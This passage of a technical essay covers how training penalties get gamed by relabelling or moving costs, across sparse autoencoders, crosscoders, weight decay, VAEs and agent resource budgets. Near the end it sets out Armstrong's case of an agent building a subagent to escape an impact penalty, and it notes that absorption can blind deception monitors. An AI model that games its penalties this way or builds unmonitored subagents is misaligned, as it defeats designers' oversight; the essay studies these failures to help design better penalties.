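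Ge and colleagues only capped the length of decoder columns at 1, and they used the optimizer's tendency to exploit this loophole to prune features. L1 favours weak activations and long decoder columns, so the column of any feature that helps the reconstruction should grow until it reaches the cap. After training, they deleted the features whose columns were shorter than 0.99.

Another fix leaves the lengths free and includes them in the penalty:

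$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \, \|d_i\|_2$$

Dividing $f_i$ by ten and multiplying $d_i$ by ten leaves this sum unchanged. Either way, the penalty now depends only on the size of each feature's contribution to the reconstruction, which rescaling cannot change.

### Why active features come out too weak

Without the loophole, L1 still measures total strength and not the number of features. Take a single feature whose true strength is 1, with $\lambda = 1$. Training minimizes

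$$(1 - f)^2 + f$$

The derivative is zero at $f = 1/2$, where the loss is 0.75, compared with 1 at the correct value, $f = 1$. The penalized quantity is half as large, but one feature is active in both cases. Interpretability researchers call this underestimate shrinkage.

For a feature of true strength $g$ and a penalty coefficient $\lambda$, the best value is $g - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Every feature that stays above zero therefore loses the same amount, which is a larger share of a weak feature's strength. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 10 is reduced to 9.5, and one of strength 0.4 is reduced to zero.

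Shrinkage makes the reconstruction worse, so it is not relabelling. It resembles a trade-off because the objective includes the reconstruction error, but the designer meant to trade accuracy for fewer features. When a feature only gets weaker, the autoencoder loses accuracy without becoming easier to interpret.

Ge and colleagues repaired their autoencoders after training. They froze the encoder, so that the same features stayed active, and retrained the decoder and a scale for each feature on reconstruction error alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution that correcting the scales may not be enough, because the penalty can also cause the autoencoder to learn poor directions.

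In a July 2026 audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal measured the distortion in a case with known answers. Bal trained a tiny network to represent 32 synthetic concepts in 8 dimensions. The network dropped the 10 least important concepts and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 features on the network's activations, some with an L1 penalty and others with TopK, a design without a penalty. To test for shrinkage, Bal fixed which features were active on 5,000 new activations and re-optimized only their strengths.

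| | Active features | Fall in reconstruction error | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The 91 per cent figure alone would overstate the harm from L1, because the TopK autoencoder also improved by 65 per cent. An encoder estimates the strengths quickly, so optimizing them separately for each input will nearly always give a better result. The last column is better evidence of shrinkage, because only the L1 autoencoder's strengths were consistently too low. Bal notes that absolute numbers from an easy, artificial setting don't carry over to production models.

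### Gated and TopK designs

An encoder has two jobs. It decides which features are active, and it estimates how strong they are. A sparsity penalty is useful for the decision but biases the estimate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave each job its own calculation in what they call a Gated autoencoder:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{mag}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{mag}}\big)$$

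The gate values $\pi(x)$ come from their own weights and bias. A feature is active only if its gate value is positive, and the right-hand factor then sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate:

$$\|x - \hat{x}(\tilde{f})\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

Without the third term, the optimizer could exploit the rescaling loophole again. The gate depends only on the sign of $\pi$, so the optimizer could shrink every positive value almost to zero, keeping the same gates open with almost no penalty. The third term prevents this by requiring the gate values to reconstruct $x$ by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder. The gate values can still shrink somewhat, but the final reconstruction does not use them.

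The gate and the strength share their directions and differ only in scale and bias, which saves parameters. The encoder then behaves like a ReLU with a jump, which outputs zero below a threshold and the full strength above it.

On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as standard ones for similar reconstruction quality, and shrinkage disappeared at typical settings. Gated autoencoders take up to 50 per cent more computation per training step, so the standard ones had 50 per cent more features in the comparison. In a small blind study, human raters found features from the two kinds of autoencoder about equally interpretable.

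TopK removes the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. The designer sets $k$ directly, so the optimizer has no penalty to reduce by shrinking activations. In Bal's tests with about four active features, TopK had a reconstruction error of 0.0106, compared with 0.0143 for L1. It also found the directions of all 22 well-represented concepts, while L1 found 77 per cent of them.

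Under TopK, a feature that stops ranking among the top $k$ receives no gradient and can stay inactive permanently, so designers add an auxiliary loss to revive such features. TopK also gives every input the same number of features, regardless of its complexity. The BatchTopK variant relaxes this constraint by choosing the largest values across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others.

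### A feature with exceptions

Even an exact count of active features is only a stand-in for how easy an explanation is to read. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that sparse autoencoders can lower the count by making each feature's meaning more complicated.

A readable autoencoder would activate both a "short" feature and a general "starts with S" feature for the word "short". But because "short" starts with S, the autoencoder can build the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and switch off the general feature for that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

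| | Two separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" is active on | All words with S | All words with S except "short" |
| The "short" feature adds | "short" | "short" and "starts with S" |
| Features active on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Reconstruction is equally good with or without absorption. Absorption relocates the general information from an active feature, which the penalty counts, to a more specific feature's decoder weights, which it doesn't.

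Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Let $u_1$ be the direction of the general concept and $u_2$ that of the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | $u_1 - \delta u_2$ | $u_1$ |
| Specific feature | $u_2$ | $u_2 + \delta u_1$ |

When both concepts are present, the input is $u_1 + u_2$. The general feature then has strength $1 - \delta$ and the specific one has strength 1, so the decoder produces

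$$(1-\delta)u_1 + u_2 + \delta u_1 = u_1 + u_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If both concepts occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the general one occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average penalty is proportional to

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. With the probabilities from the paper's simulation, 5 and 20 per cent, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

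Part of this reduction comes from the rescaling loophole, however, because the specific feature's decoder column has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. If the penalty includes decoder lengths, an input with both concepts contributes $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, this falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. Absorption therefore still lowers the penalty after the loophole is closed, but by less.

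Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a simulation, training an autoencoder with four features on data containing four concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When one concept appeared only together with another, absorption occurred, but the two unrelated concepts were unaffected.

Absorption was partial in less tidy data. When the general concept varied in strength, its feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input with both concepts, and did not fire if the general concept was a little weaker than usual. When the specific concept appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general feature still fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. Someone who read only these firing strengths would conclude that the general concept was weakly present, when it was fully present.

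### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a concept with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They studied Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for that model. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the first letter directly from the model's activations. No autoencoder had features that matched the probes.

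One autoencoder had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". As a classifier, it had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But it did not fire on "short", where another feature, active on variants of that word, fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as close to the S probe as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S".

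The researchers then switched off the "short" feature while the model was spelling the word. This changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. If they removed the S direction from the "short" feature beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the absorbed S direction, not from the rest of the feature.

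To measure how often this happened, they counted words for which the probe detected the first letter, no feature for that letter activated, and one other feature that pointed partly in the letter's direction had by far the largest effect on the spelling. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. It also occurred in TopK autoencoders, which makes sense because switching off a redundant feature frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

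The count is probably too low, since it misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed concept. It also doesn't work in the model's later layers, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, measures absorption from the features' alignment with the probe rather than their effect on spelling, so it also covers later layers.

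A feature can be silent for reasons other than absorption. In Bal's synthetic model, 2 of the 22 concepts matched a feature's direction almost perfectly in a well-trained TopK autoencoder, but the feature never fired for them. The small network had placed these concepts exactly opposite other concepts, and the autoencoder learned one feature for each shared axis. Each feature fired only for the concept at one end, because the encoder discards negative values. None of these concepts implied another, so this was not absorption. The spelling experiment avoids this confusion by counting a case as absorption only if a different feature carries the missing information.

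How much absorption matters depends on the use. Someone who sees that the "short" feature is active can work out that the word starts with S, so the shorter description may be fine for reading a single input. Absorption is much worse for monitoring. If a feature seems to detect deception but doesn't fire on some kinds because more specific features have absorbed them, a monitor that relies on the general feature will miss those kinds. Looking at the examples that activate the feature most strongly won't reveal the gap, because the missed cases are inputs where it doesn't fire.

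Chanin and colleagues doubt that changing the size or sparsity of an autoencoder can solve the problem. They suggest building a hierarchy of features into the design, and point out that traces of absorption might help researchers discover which concepts imply others.

### Choosing the number of active features

Weakening sparsity by allowing more active features might reduce absorption, but in the first-letter task it led to more false alarms. Letter features in autoencoders with few active features were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in autoencoders with many active features caught more words. The best balance was at roughly 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but it varied by letter, so Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as optimal settings.

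Extreme sparsity can remove a concept without shifting it to other features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeated the first-letter test and again found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders. But in autoencoders with an ordinary ReLU encoder and fewer than about 50 active features, the features closest to a letter fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of its words, and no other feature absorbed the rest. These autoencoders had no feature for the letter. A test that measures only absorption would not count the missing words as failures, so a low absorption rate can mean either that the letter feature is complete or that it doesn't exist.

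Reconstruction error doesn't show how many features should be active, because it nearly always falls as more become active. Bal's inputs contained 1.6 active concepts on average. A TopK autoencoder with 13 active features had an error of 0.0003, compared with 0.0106 for one with four. Yet it found the directions of only 11 per cent of the well-represented concepts, while the sparser one found them all. But in a later run with more tightly controlled training, the 13-feature setting found 18 of the 22, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

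### Features that only seem new

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes activations from two models at once. Researchers use it to find what changed when developers trained a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Each feature has one strength $f_j$ shared by both models and a separate decoder vector for each model. A feature whose decoder vector for the base model has length zero seems to represent something that only the chat model contains.

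Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the sparsity penalty can create this appearance. The standard penalty already includes decoder lengths, so it has no rescaling loophole:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|_2 \right)$$

But the formula penalizes a feature's contribution to each model separately, so it also shrinks each contribution separately. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, with $\lambda = 1$. The earlier formula gives 1.5 for the chat model and zero for the base model. In the crosscoder, the concept then appears to be new in the chat model, although both models share it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

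The same penalty also fails to discourage splitting a shared feature into duplicates, which is called latent decoupling (autoencoder features are also known as latents). If a concept has strength 1 in both models, one shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. Separate features for the chat model and the base model incur $\lambda$ each, for the same total, but twice as many features are active and each looks specific to one model.

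Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model. They then measured how well each feature explained the base model's activations. If the information was in the part of those activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, shrinkage had removed it, and if it was in the part that other features had reconstructed, the concept had been duplicated. By their thresholds, most of the 3,176 features were not specific to the chat model.

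A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average of 100 active features largely avoided both problems. It doesn't penalize the length of decoder vectors, so shrinking the base vector to zero wouldn't reduce any penalty. It does limit the number of active features, and a duplicate would count toward that limit.

The two crosscoders captured about the same amount of information overall. When the researchers added the features' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, both crosscoders brought the predictions closer to the real chat model's, reducing the KL divergence by 59 per cent over whole answers and by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens measured.

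The researchers used decoder lengths to rank features by how specific they appeared to be to the chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of the features reduced the divergence on those first tokens by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so decoder lengths did not help identify what chat training had added. Ranking the L1 crosscoder's features by the researchers' own measure worked well.

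The artifacts also appeared in L1 crosscoders trained by other researchers, and BatchTopK's advantage held for models from the Llama 3 family. All the tests used the middle layers of fairly small models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later method for comparing models before and after narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK to avoid these problems.

### Weight decay before a normalization layer

Weight decay, or L2 regularization, is a much older penalty with the same scale problem as L1 in an unconstrained autoencoder. It adds $\lambda \|w\|_2^2$ to the loss to keep a network's weights $w$ small, in the hope that the network will learn a simpler function and generalize better. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. Halving all the weights just before such a layer halves the layer's inputs, and the layer undoes the change.

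van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, spelled out the consequence. If the output $y$ is the same for $w$ and $\alpha w$, the optimizer can make the penalty as small as it likes without simplifying the function. Measured against the intended cost, the whole fall in the penalty is relabelling.

The smaller weights do affect training, though. When the weights halve, the gradient doubles, so a step of plain gradient descent is twice as long and the vector it changes is half as long. In terms of the weights' direction, which is all that matters to the output, the effective learning rate is

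$$\eta_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|_2^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate that the designer set. Halving the weights quadruples it. Without weight decay, the weights tend to grow during training and the effective learning rate sinks toward zero.

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier with normalization in every layer except the last. Weight decay raised its CIFAR-100 test accuracy from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Applying decay only to the last layer, where it could constrain the function, made little difference. They also trained a network without decay but rescaled its weights after every epoch to match the sizes in the network with decay. Each rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged, yet the procedure reproduced almost the entire gain, so most of the benefit came from the effect of weight size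 on later training.

A designer who discovered the loophole and removed the penalty as useless would therefore have lost about four points of accuracy. But the side effect can also destabilize training. Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training*, found that once a network fits its training data well, the gradients become too weak to counter the decay. The weights then shrink and the effective learning rate rises until a few oversized steps move the network away from its solution. The loss jumps, the large gradients make the weights grow again, and the cycle repeats. Holding the size of the weights fixed stopped the cycles.

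### A code that the decoder ignores

A variational autoencoder learns to compress data into a short code $z$ and to reconstruct the data from it. The encoder gives a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes for each input $x$, and the decoder gives a probability $p(x \mid z)$ to each possible input. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[-\log p(x \mid z)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

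Here $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the input $x$. The KL term penalizes information about $x$ in the code and is zero if the code is pure noise drawn from $p(z)$.

A weak decoder reconstructs the data poorly unless the code carries information. But some decoders can model the data very well without a code, for example by predicting each pixel from the pixels before it. Suppose such a decoder needs 100 nats to describe an image by itself. If a code supplies 20 of those nats, the reconstruction term falls to 80 and the KL term rises to 20, so the total is still 100 and optimization does not favor using the code.

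In practice it usually loses something. The objective is equal to

$$-\log p(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The last term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the ideal one for that decoder. Encoders are rarely ideal, so using the code slightly worsens the training objective. If the decoder ignores the code, the ideal distribution is $p(z)$, which the encoder can match exactly. The KL term in the objective then falls to zero, and the 20 nats of information move to the decoder's own predictions.

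Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. The model may describe the data as well as ever, which is enough for generating images, but a designer who wanted a compact summary of each image gets noise. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, a 2016 paper by Chen, Kingma and colleagues, addresses this by limiting which pixels the decoder can use. If the decoder predicts each pixel only from its near neighbours, it can handle texture by itself, but information about the overall shape has to go through the code.

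## Penalties that do not change when a cost is relabelled or moved

If a client penalizes every word in a report, appendix included, the writer cannot reduce the penalty by moving 400 words to the appendix. Designers can find penalties of this kind by listing the changes that would lower the current penalty without lowering the cost, then choosing a penalty that those changes do not affect.

Let $G$ be such a list of transformations of a model, for example rescaling its activations or moving text from the reasoning to the answer. Each one leaves the model's behaviour the same, or at least leaves the cost $C$ the same. A penalty $P$ is invariant under $G$ if

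$$P(g(m)) = P(m) \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every model } m$$

If a penalty does not change under certain changes to a model, an optimizer cannot reduce the penalty by making only those changes. For example, rescaling changes the L1 penalty but not the L0 count.

The list of changes that leave the penalty the same should exclude any that actually save something. For example, removing units that never activate saves computation without changing a network's output. If the designer wants to save computation, the penalty should fall when those units are removed.

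### The lowest penalty among equivalent networks

There is a general way to build an invariant penalty. If the transformations in $G$ can be undone and combined, they sort models into groups of equivalents, written $m' \sim m$. The designer then charges each model the lowest penalty found anywhere in its group:

$$P^*(m) = \inf_{m' \sim m} P(m')$$

Every member of a group of equivalent solutions has the same penalty, so an optimizer cannot lower the penalty by moving within the group. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, use the broadest grouping, in which two networks are equivalent whenever they compute the same function.

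The minimum has a simple formula for a single ReLU unit with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$. The unit turns an input $x$ into $a \max(0, wx)$. For any $c > 0$, the weights $cw$ and $a/c$ give the same output. Weight decay on the pair, taken as half the sum of squares, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(c^2 w^2 + \frac{a^2}{c^2}\right)$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is zero when $c^2 = |a|/|w|$. Each of the two terms in brackets then equals $|aw|$, so the minimum is $|aw|$. With $w = 8$ and $a = 0.5$, the penalty starts at about 32.1. Rescaling both weights to 2 lowers it to 4, which is $8 \times 0.5$. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) proves the same result for units with many inputs, where the length of the incoming weight vector replaces $|w|$.

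Relabelling can therefore reduce the weight decay penalty from 32.1 to 4, but to go lower the optimizer has to change the function. Van Laarhoven showed that for weights before a normalization layer, the lowest penalty over all rescalings is zero for every function. Working out the minimum is therefore a useful check on any proposed penalty, because a minimum of zero for every model means the penalty doesn't measure anything that the transformations preserve.

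The formula describes the optimum, which training may not reach. It implies that weight decay acts like an L1 penalty on the outgoing weights and should switch many units off. But according to *PathProx* (2022), gradient descent with weight decay rarely produces such sparse networks.

### The path norm

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, apply the same idea to deep networks. Their path norm multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and combines the products:

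$$\phi_p(w) = \left(\sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{e \in \text{path}} |w_e|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With one input and one hidden unit there is a single path, and the path norm is $|aw|$. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight on each path through it by $c$ and divides the next by $c$, so the product of the weights along each path does not change. In larger networks the path norm corresponds to the minimum of a penalty based on the largest incoming weights of any unit, and no longer to the minimum of the sum of squares.

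ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, has around $10^{53}$ paths, according to *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026). But paths share segments, so a single pass through the network is enough to compute the sum over them. Other penalties may not have such a shortcut. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) notes that the minimum of a distance between two networks over all rescalings may be difficult to compute.

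The path norm also illustrates what happens when an optimizer uses a transformation that nobody listed. For example, the optimizer could replace a unit with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weight. All three networks below compute $4\max(0, x)$.

| Network | Half the sum of squares | Path norm, $p = 2$ | Path norm, $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, weights 8 and 0.5 | 32.1 | 4 | 4 |
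| One unit, weights 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 units, weights 2 and 0.02 | 200 | 0.4 | 4 |

Rescaling can't change the $p = 2$ norm, but copying cuts it tenfold. Neyshabur and colleagues use copying to prove that in networks of three or more layers, a low norm of this kind doesn't limit what the network can fit unless its width is also limited. Copying doesn't lower the $p = 1$ norm, but adding two units whose outputs cancel raises it, and this also leaves the function unchanged.

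Training can also depend on the scale of the weights when the penalty does not. Gradient descent can take different steps from two networks that compute the same function, and a single step can leave them computing different functions. Neyshabur and colleagues unbalanced their starting networks by multiplying the incoming weights of randomly chosen units by large factors and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factors. On four image datasets, two standard optimizers then did much worse, often with errors too large to fit on the plots. Path-SGD, whose steps don't depend on this scaling, gave identical curves from both starts. Rescaling can also speed up training. Lebeurrier and colleagues rescaled a network once, before training, and it reached the same accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set in about a third fewer epochs.

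### The same pattern in sparse autoencoders

Rescaling a sparse autoencoder feature turns its strength $f$ and decoder column $d$ into $cf$ and $d/c$. With no limit on $c$, the lowest L1 penalty is zero. If columns may be no longer than 1, then $c$ must be at least $\|d\|_2$, and the lowest possible strength is

$$f\,\|d\|_2$$

The norm-weighted L1 penalty is one fix for the rescaling loophole. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes it as probably the most important change to how the company's interpretability team trained autoencoders. For analysis, the team converts each trained autoencoder into an equivalent one with columns of length 1, for which the norm-weighted penalty and ordinary L1 are equal. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) calls the penalty "reparameterisation-invariant L1".

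This L1 penalty can stay almost level while the number of active features changes. Anthropic reports one case in which the number of active features fell by 30 per cent when training ran for twice as long with half as many features, while L1 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent. Anthropic also still listed shrinkage as a problem to work on.

### Counting every channel

The equivalent remedy for relocation is to charge for the total. If a model can put work into several channels, such as its reasoning, its answer, tool calls and helper models, the penalty becomes

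$$P = \sum_k p_k n_k$$

where $n_k$ is the amount used in channel $k$ and $p_k$ its price. For a model that only writes text, this is easy. Counting all tokens at the same price makes the penalty invariant under moving reasoning into the answer.

Agents that use tools are harder to penalize accurately, because a token count misses much of what they cost. Each tool call usually starts a new turn, and the model has to reread its whole context. Suppose an agent with a context of 20,000 tokens makes ten calls that each return 1,000 tokens, then reads everything once more to write its answer. If it makes the calls one at a time, it reads 275,000 tokens. If it makes them all in one turn, it reads 50,000. The context ends at 30,000 tokens either way. Cached context costs little to reread, but the difference still adds up. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that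 at similar context sizes, runs with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much.

Even without a penalty, use of one channel can fall while use of another rises. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) describes tests in which a compressor shortened the past reasoning in agents' context. With Kimi models, new reasoning fell by 13.8 per cent, but tool calls rose from 1,990 to 2,384. Three runs accounted for 208 of the extra calls, and agents based on DeepSeek and MiniMax models reasoned less and gave fewer responses. The results are therefore not evidence of a general tendency, but counting only Kimi's reasoning tokens would have overestimated the saving.

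*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) lists the resources that software built around a model can spend: model calls, context, persistent storage, memory traffic and verification. For one task on $n$ items, the work required grows in proportion to

$$\frac{n^2}{C + S} + n$$

where $C$ here is the size of the active context and $S$ that of persistent memory. Only the sum matters. A penalty on context alone could therefore push an agent to keep its notes in memory, with the same total storage and the same amount of work.

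What each count includes matters as much as which channels are counted. *The Default Trap* (2026) counts all attempted tool calls, including errors and repeats, in both failed and successful episodes. *R^3-Bench* (2026) counts only tool actions that do problem-solving computation and excludes routine file operations. That seems reasonable for a benchmark, but a training penalty with the same exclusion would reward any method of doing the work that the counter mistook for a file operation. *Router-R1* (2025) trains a model to consult other models and penalizes it for the tokens they write, at a rate that depends on their size. The formula omits the router's own tokens, so the router could do more of the work itself without increasing its penalty. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that excessive control of tool calls may shift cost to planning, routing or verification.

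Counting all the resources an agent uses also gets harder as it gains tools, because each new tool is another place it can put work. The coverage result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* suggests the same trend, although it concerns qualities of the output rather than resources.

### Exchange rates

Channels are measured in different units, so they have to be converted to a common scale before they can be added. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) converts everything to money, adding the price of the tokens to the price of the calls to each tool. *MAO-ARAG* (2025) trains with a penalty that adds up tokens, sequential turns and retrieval calls, which it has to scale because their ranges differ so much. Different types of tokens also need different prices. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) prices new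 input, cache writes, cache reads and output separately, and notes that two runs with similar token totals can differ several-fold in dollars.

A wrong rate brings the cost shift back. Suppose a piece of work takes $n_1$ units in channel 1 or $n_2$ units in channel 2. The real costs per unit are $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the penalty charges $p_1$ and $p_2$. Moving the work to channel 2 lowers the penalty if $p_2 n_2 < p_1 n_1$, and raises the real cost if $c_2 n_2 > c_1 n_1$. Both happen when

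$$\frac{c_1}{c_2} < \frac{n_2}{n_1} < \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

If a penalty prices two resources in the same ratio as their real costs, the optimizer cannot lower the penalty by swapping one for the other in a way that raises the real cost. The more the penalty underprices one resource relative to the other, the more kinds of work the optimizer will move to it at a loss. For example, suppose a thousand tokens of reasoning really cost 1 cent and a call to a helper model costs 2 cents, but the penalty charges 1 cent for the tokens and only half a cent for the call. Replacing 1,500 tokens of reasoning with one call then lowers the penalty from 1.5 cents to 0.5 but raises the real cost from 1.5 cents to 2.

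*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) shows that the rate charged for tool calls can strongly affect which model gets the work. Models of several sizes propose strategies for a task, and a formula that weighs cost against value assigns the work. On 100 tasks, raising a simulated charge for tool calls from zero to its highest setting cut the share of the largest model (32 billion parameters) from 23 to 11 per cent and raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share from 18 to 28 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the charge matches the harm done by the delay from a tool call.

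Compute is probably the most stable common unit for a training penalty, since it doesn't change with providers' prices. But it leaves out waiting time. Ten searches run in parallel use as much compute as ten run in sequence and finish much sooner. A designer who cares about both has to choose how much compute a second of waiting is worth, because measuring the machine can't determine it.

### Prices and caps

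A hard cap on each channel needs no exchange rate, because each quantity is compared only with its own limit. It also limits how much work can move into any channel. But use below the cap is unpenalized, so an agent can still move work from a nearly full channel to one with room, even if the work takes more resources there. A cap also does not account for how much a little more use of the channel would achieve. TNT, the method that limits direct answers to mathematics problems, therefore sets a separate cap for each question.

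In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) directly compared caps with graduated penalties. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks by writing code over many turns. Each prompt stated a budget, and the agent saw how much remained at every turn. Some of the eleven training objectives cut the agent off at the budget or gave a fixed score for exceeding it. Others penalized the agent more the further it went over.

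Penalizing overspending clearly beat training on task success alone, but no objective was best on every measure. A penalty that grew smoothly beyond the budget most often gave the highest success within a given budget. A fixed score of −1 for any overspending generally produced the best compliance. Cutting runs off has a drawback in training, because the model can still learn how to solve the task from a run that goes over budget.

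Lamb and colleagues trained a separate policy for each resource: tokens, calls to applications, or turns. A budget of turns does not limit how many tokens the agent writes in each turn. They also point out that work can move between tasks. If a constraint covers average use over all budgets, an agent can exceed tight budgets and make up for it by using less than generous ones allow. With budgets of 10 and 50 turns, using 20 turns every time stays under the average of 30 but exceeds every 10-turn budget. They therefore learn a separate penalty weight for each budget.

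### An agent that builds another agent

Counting the total cost is hardest when an agent can create new channels for it. Some proposals for safe AI penalize an agent's own influence, measured by how well it could achieve various goals if it tried. The safety researcher Armstrong objects in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the agent can build a second agent, or subagent, whose influence the penalty does not count.

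In Armstrong's main example, a robot on a grid gets a reward for pressing a blue button, worth less the longer it takes. The penalty depends on how quickly the robot could press a red button, compared with how quickly it could have done so had it stayed put. The robot starts eight moves from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 9 turns but passes close to the red one, while the route that avoids any penalty takes 28. If the reward shrinks by 10 per cent per turn, it is worth 0.39 by the direct route and 0.05 by the long one.

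The robot can instead stay where it is and build a subagent that takes the direct route. When the subagent passes next to the red button, it could press the button in one move, but the robot is still eight moves away, so the robot's penalty is zero. The robot benefits as long as building the subagent takes fewer than 19 turns and triggers no penalty. The subagent must also ignore the robot's orders, because a robot that could order it onto the red button would have more influence.

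The penalty still covers what the subagent will do, but no longer what it could do. If the red button lay on the direct route, the robot would only have to wait for the subagent to press it, so the robot's measured influence would rise. Other versions of the penalty are weaker. If each turn is compared only with doing nothing on that turn, a robot that does nothing after building the subagent incurs no further penalty, whatever the subagent does.

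The obvious repair is to add the subagent's influence to the total, but that requires defining a subagent, a problem Armstrong considers unsolved and perhaps unsolvable. A boulder rolling past the red button could do the same job as a simple robot, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have chosen. Counting everyone's influence avoids the need for a definition, but might give the agent a reason to limit people's influence. Another suggestion is to penalize leaving the state that existed before the subagent, which requires recognizing only that state. Armstrong replies that this penalty would also have to exceed the penalty for not building the subagent, which can keep growing while the penalty after building it stays at zero.

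Helper models raise a milder form of the same problem. A developer can measure compute at the processor, whichever program is using it, so the total includes compute used by subagents on the developer's own machines, even if nobody has identified them. It misses only work done on other machines. There is no comparable way to measure influence, so Armstrong's objection is much more serious for penalties on influence than for penalties on computation.

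### Substitution under an invariant penalty

Even if none of the listed transformations changes a penalty, the penalty can still fall because the model does worse work. For example, Qwen3-4B became less thorough under a length penalty that counted both reasoning and answer.

Closing a loophole can even increase such harm if the coefficient stays the same. While rescaling is unpenalized, the optimizer can lower an autoencoder's L1 penalty without weakening any feature's contribution, so shrinkage becomes a problem only once the penalty is invariant to rescaling. A designer who makes a penalty invariant should therefore choose the coefficient again, starting low, in line with the economic case for weak incentives.

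## Limits that hold for costs nobody measured

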